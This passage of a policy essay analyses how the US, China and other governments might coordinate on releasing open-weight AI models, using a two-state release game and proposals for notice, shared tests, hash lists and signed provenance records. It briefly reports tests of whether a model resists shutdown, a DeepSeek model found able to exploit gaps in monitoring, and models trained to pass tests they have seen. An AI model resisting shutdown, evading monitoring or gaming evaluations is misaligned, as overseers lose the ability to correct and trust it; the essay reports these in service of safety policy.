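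Commercial haste fits more of the evidence. Laboratories compete to release first, and a safety evaluation can delay a launch or produce an embarrassing result. Western companies have also become less transparent. Stanford (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring, and the researchers assessed Mistral on a closed model, but IBM's score rose under the same criteria. Dated test records would show whether a laboratory ran its safety tests after the launch or had the results by then and left them out.

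Legal duties probably explain some of DeepSeek's recent improvement. If so, a laboratory would probably write much fuller documentation for a model above the European threshold than for a smaller one released the same month, and Chinese companies with no business in Europe would probably write less than DeepSeek. If those companies write just as much, domestic pressure or a change of mind is a better explanation.

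Some evidence also suggests that developers define safety around political content. Kimi K2 Thinking followed the party line much more closely in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if its developer had prepared it for Chinese regulators. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused similar work presented as a series of practical tasks. A laboratory that tests mainly with lists of questions could easily miss that weakness, but so could one that ran out of time to test for it.

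Chinese safety work covers more than censorship. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published safety evaluations, and Concordia tested whether a model would resist being shut down. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring.

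The assessments that companies submit to the Chinese regulator could resolve much of this uncertainty. If they cover only forbidden content, the laboratories may never have tested some models for help with hacking or biological weapons. If they also cover those dangers, the results exist, but the companies or the regulator have chosen not to publish them. A laboratory could then add its results to its model cards on both hubs in an afternoon.

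## What could governments still agree on about releasing open weights?

Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights in one country, people in every other country can get them, and no government can recall the copies. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of public hands therefore depends on every other government whose laboratories have a model with that ability.

### A release game with two states

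Suppose states A and B each have a laboratory with a powerful new model. Each government can restrict the weights or let the laboratory release them. Its choice depends on three quantities:

- b is the benefit a state gets from its own release, such as customers and influence abroad.
- h is the harm each state suffers once one of the models is public anywhere.
- k is the extra harm to each state if the other model becomes public too. It is probably smaller than h, because a criminal who already has one such model gains less from another.

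The table uses the illustrative values b = 4, h = 6 and k = 1. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| A releases | −2, −6 | −3, −3 |

If B restricts, A gets 0 by restricting and −2 by releasing, so it restricts. If B releases, A gets −6 by restricting and −3 by releasing, so it releases too, since most of the harm will happen anyway. B reasons the same way. Both states prefer the top left cell, where both restrict, but each will restrict only if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

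How much trust does A need? If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, restricting gives A an average of −h(1 − p), and releasing gives it b − h − k(1 − p). Restricting is better when

p > (b − k) / (h − k)

With the numbers above, A has to be more than 60 percent sure of B.

When b is greater than h, a state prefers to release whatever the other does. If b is 8, for example, A gets 2 instead of 0 by releasing when B restricts, and 1 instead of −6 when B releases. If both states are in this position, both release and each gets 1. They would each get 0 if both restricted, so they have no reason to want an agreement. The prisoner's dilemma, in which both release although both would be better off restricting, arises only when b is between h and h + k, which here means between 6 and 7. This range is wide only if the second model adds a lot of harm, perhaps because it is good at something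 the first one can't do.

The states may also value release differently. If b is 8 for A and 4 for B, A releases whatever B does and B releases too, which leaves A with 1 and B with −3. B could offer A something unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs, for as long as A restricts release. An offer worth between 2 and 3 would leave both better off and give A no reason to cheat. The United States and China could conceivably make such a bargain, because they held their September 2026 talks on AI within a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

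#### What a working block would change

A block that kept out every foreign copy, along with the harm foreigners do with theirs, would turn this into two separate decisions. A would suffer only from its own release, so with b at 4 and h at 6 it would restrict whatever B did. An imperfect block can have the same effect. If it stops a share c of the harm from B's release, A prefers to restrict even when B releases, as long as

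c > (b − k) / (h − k)

This is the same threshold as before, 60 percent. A good enough block can therefore replace trust.

Real blocks probably fall far short of isolating a country from downloadable models. People in China can still reach mirrors of Hugging Face despite the firewall, and someone abroad can use a model to attack a Chinese hospital without the weights entering China. Separate hubs therefore leave governments' incentives to agree roughly unchanged. They could make agreement less likely if a government overestimates how well its block works and sees no need to negotiate.

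The game also leaves out other producers, such as France's Mistral, and treats restriction as permanent, though it usually only delays access. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. An agreement would lengthen that gap, giving software makers more time to fix flaws found with the closed models.

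### Disagreements about the payoffs

People who want release thresholds think h rises steeply above some level of ability. They would let laboratories publish weights freely below that level, but above it laboratories would have to withhold the weights or prove that release is safe. Their main argument is that a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be corrected. American companies that sell closed models have urged governments to set stronger safeguards, and limits on open models would also remove some of these companies' cheapest competitors.

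Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere once such models are freely available. This is a strong argument against restricting alone, which gives A its worst payoff in the game, but not against a joint restriction. Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. That objection does apply to a joint restriction, because an agreement between two governments could entrench those companies.

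Supporters of open release also think it makes everyone safer. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models give them another option, as they did for Hugging Face in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. If defenders gain more from public weights than attackers do, h could be small or even negative, and there would be no reason to restrict release. The balance probably varies by field. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but there is no equally quick fix for a new pathogen.

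Others put national security first. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Hedlin, more mildly, wants Washington to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field to China.

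China would lose more than the United States from an equal limit on open weights. According to Mozilla figures cited by Hall, seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, whereas the leading American companies mostly sell closed models. China would give up its main route to foreign users and could reasonably ask for something in return.

### Sharma's argument, and countries that use both

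Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks this debate focuses too much on the weights. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the larger contest is over whose models other countries build on, and that a country can become dependent on what surrounds a model even if it owns a copy of the weights.

She draws a comparison with telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Leaving a Chinese supplier was also expensive for the United States. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and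 the work was still unfinished six years later.

Sharma accepts that weights differ from a telephone switch, because a country can copy them and keep them forever. The dependence comes from other parts of the system. A ministry that runs a Chinese model may also use Chinese chips, rent a Chinese cloud and hire engineers whom Huawei trained. It will also want the next version of the model, which only the developer can supply. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026.

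Sharma acknowledges that the dependence is still shallow. Engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and a ministry can retrain on an American model next quarter. American companies also give models away to sell other things. Sharma sees a difference in that Chinese profits fund a state-backed programme of chips and data centres, but that doesn't make it harder for a customer to leave. Her argument is best read as a forecast, which she suggests checking by seeing whether countries that now mix American and Chinese models stop doing so.

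Southeast Asia is the clearest example of that mixing. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of its SEA-LION model on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If one supplier stops publishing, the programme still has its regional training data and experience with another supplier's model. The United States and China are both seeking influence in the region, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), which gives its governments some room to bargain.

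Malaysia's experience shows how limited that room can be. Sharma recounts that in 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The United States has also been an unreliable supplier. It announced limits on other countries' access to computing power in January 2025 and withdrew them by May. Its brief export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave governments another reason to keep weights that nobody can switch off.

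Countries like these would lose from an agreement between Washington and Beijing to withhold weights, and might well see it as a cartel. They would gain more from an agreement on testing or warnings, since they use the models but mostly lack the staff to evaluate them. If Sharma is right, they would also need affordable computing power and financing, which a release agreement doesn't provide. She recommends that the United States offer both along with good open models.

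### Where governments talk about AI

#### The US-China AI Dialogue

Open weights were supposed to be on the agenda of the new US-China talks. In July, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, wrote that the September round would confront "open-source risks". During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, he and President Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, gives the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits" but doesn't define an incident.

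Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The only concrete guardrail Bessent described was that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. None of these statements mentions open weights, so if the two sides discussed them, they have announced no result.

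The dialogue has at least survived a dispute over Chinese models. In October, China's commerce ministry condemned the US order to remove Chinese AI from civilian agencies. In the same statement, the ministry asked Washington to "make good use" of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Washington also wants limits on such talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan.

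#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China favours a formal international body. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

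The new organisation therefore starts out favouring openness. At the signing, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called open source an important way to spread AI's benefits and praised China's experience with it, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). A body with this purpose could promote common records for open models, but it would be an odd place to negotiate limits on their release.

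#### The network of safety institutes and the scientific report

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It compares testing methods and doesn't set rules for release. Open weights help with this work because every institute can run the same model, and the network's first joint exercise tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

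The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, deals with open weights most directly. Its 2026 edition warns that developers can't recall them, that users can remove their safeguards more easily and that nobody can monitor their use. It also says they help research, especially by people with few resources. China backed that edition but the United States did not, although it had backed the first one in 2025. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, but its description of the problem could save negotiators some time because experts nominated by dozens of governments have already reviewed it.

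### Notice before release

One modest proposal is for each government to tell the other before one of its laboratories publishes a very capable model. The notice could give the model's name, size, planned release date and, once the files are final, their content hashes.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma. Between those dates, the British and American institutes published their finding that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. Eleven days' warning was enough for a preliminary test, but much too short for a large organisation to replace vulnerable software.

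The split between hubs has little effect on this proposal because the notice goes out before anyone uploads the weights to any hub. Chinese laboratories already have to register some releases with their government, which would give Chinese officials information to pass on. The US government would need a comparable source for American releases.

The new incident channel could carry these notices, but it isn't ready. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A release is easier to define than an incident because it is a specific file published on a specific date.

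Notice doesn't let the other government stop a release, and a rival laboratory that hears of one may hurry its own. It also doesn't cover leaks or the derivative models that individuals publish without telling anyone. In the game, notice is useful because it raises p. If B has given notice of every major release for two years and has sent none this month, A can be more confident that B is holding back.

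### Shared tests and mutual recognition

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mutual recognition would go much further, since each government would accept the other's results instead of repeating the tests. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of medicine factories this way, after spending years checking each other's inspectors.

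Tests of AI models are harder to standardise. K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, an institute that makes three attempts has a 73 percent (0.9³) chance of seeing no successes, so two honest institutes could easily reach opposite conclusions. Foerster also told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code and act by itself. An agreement would have to specify the number of attempts, the harness and the computing budget.

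The need for secrecy also makes it harder for governments to share tests. Laboratories can train a model to pass a test they have seen, so evaluators keep some questions private, and a good test for biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Governments could instead each run their private tests on the same open-weight model and share only the scores. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a similar start, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

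Governments could begin by testing models that are already public, because neither side would need the other's permission or help to get them. If Chinese and American testers got similar results on K3, they would have some reason to trust each other's results on a model that only one of them could examine.

Separate hubs cause few problems here as long as each test result includes a content hash. A developer who downloads K3 from ModelScope can then check that it is the model the institutes tested. The result doesn't automatically apply to a quantised copy, and it may be badly wrong for an uncensored one.

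Recognition would also have to leave out political content, since no American agency will test for "core socialist values". Better candidates are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, all of which DeepSeek's new policy and the European code of practice already cover.

### Shared lists of models to remove

Deleting a model from one hub leaves copies on others, so an obvious remedy is to share the hashes of models that hubs should delete. Technology companies already share hashes of child sexual abuse images. An analyst at an organisation such as America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children confirms that an image is illegal and adds its hash to a list. Companies then compare new uploads with the list, so they never have to send each other the image.

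Terrorist material has a similar system. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, but each company decides for itself whether to remove a match.

The same method would work even across a national block for exact copies of models, such as the deepfake models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

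A list of content hashes for banned models would work much less well for altered copies than for exact ones. Lists of abuse images use perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which give similar codes to similar pictures, so a resized image still matches. Content hashes match only identical files, and hubs have no standard equivalent of PhotoDNA for models. Hubs could compare the weights directly, but each would then need a copy of every banned model.

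Governments also agree far more about abuse images than about AI models. The images are illegal almost everywhere and have no legitimate use for the public, whereas a security company may have good reasons to run an uncensored model. Terrorist material is a closer comparison because governments disagree about who is a terrorist. The industry forum avoided part of that dispute by starting with groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, which both the United States and China accept, but no such list exists for AI models.

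If governments shared a list of models to suppress, China might want to add models that imitate Xi Jinping, and the United States might want to add every version of DeepSeek. A leaked list could also help people find those models, since hubs publicly show the hashes of large files and anyone could scan them for matches.

A narrow list could avoid most of these problems. It could start with models made to produce child sexual abuse material and malware disguised as a model, like the fake OpenAI release that stole passwords in May. Security companies already exchange the hashes of malicious programs across borders. Each entry could state the reason for removal, so a hub could accept one category and ignore another. Such a list wouldn't stop a determined group from getting a powerful hacking model, but it would save each hub from rediscovering the same files.

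### Common signatures and records of parentage

A common record of origin would require the least from governments. Tools for signing a model already exist, and a signature can be checked whichever hub hosts the model, but there is no agreed place to look up each laboratory's public key. Passports are a precedent, because states share the keys that let border officers check the chip in a foreign passport through the International Civil Aviation Organization. Both China and the United States take part, so a country can confirm that a Chinese passport is genuine without trusting the Chinese government about anything else.

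The base-model entry needs a different fix because it normally points to a repository on the same hub. It could instead give the content hash of the parent model's weights. If somebody in Hangzhou fine-tuned a model from Hugging Face and uploaded the result to ModelScope, the entry would still identify the exact parent, even though ModelScope has no page for it. If a researcher later found a hidden flaw in the parent, each hub could search its own records for declared descendants and warn their users.

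These records would still depend on honest uploaders, so governments would get better records by using them mainly for warnings and not to enforce bans. Governments would also have to avoid ending up with two incompatible formats, one from the Shanghai organisation and one from American industry. The international standards committee on AI might be a better place to settle the format, because the American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to it.

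The hubs could also adopt a shared format without waiting for their governments, since it doesn't require them to delete any models or agree on which ones are dangerous.
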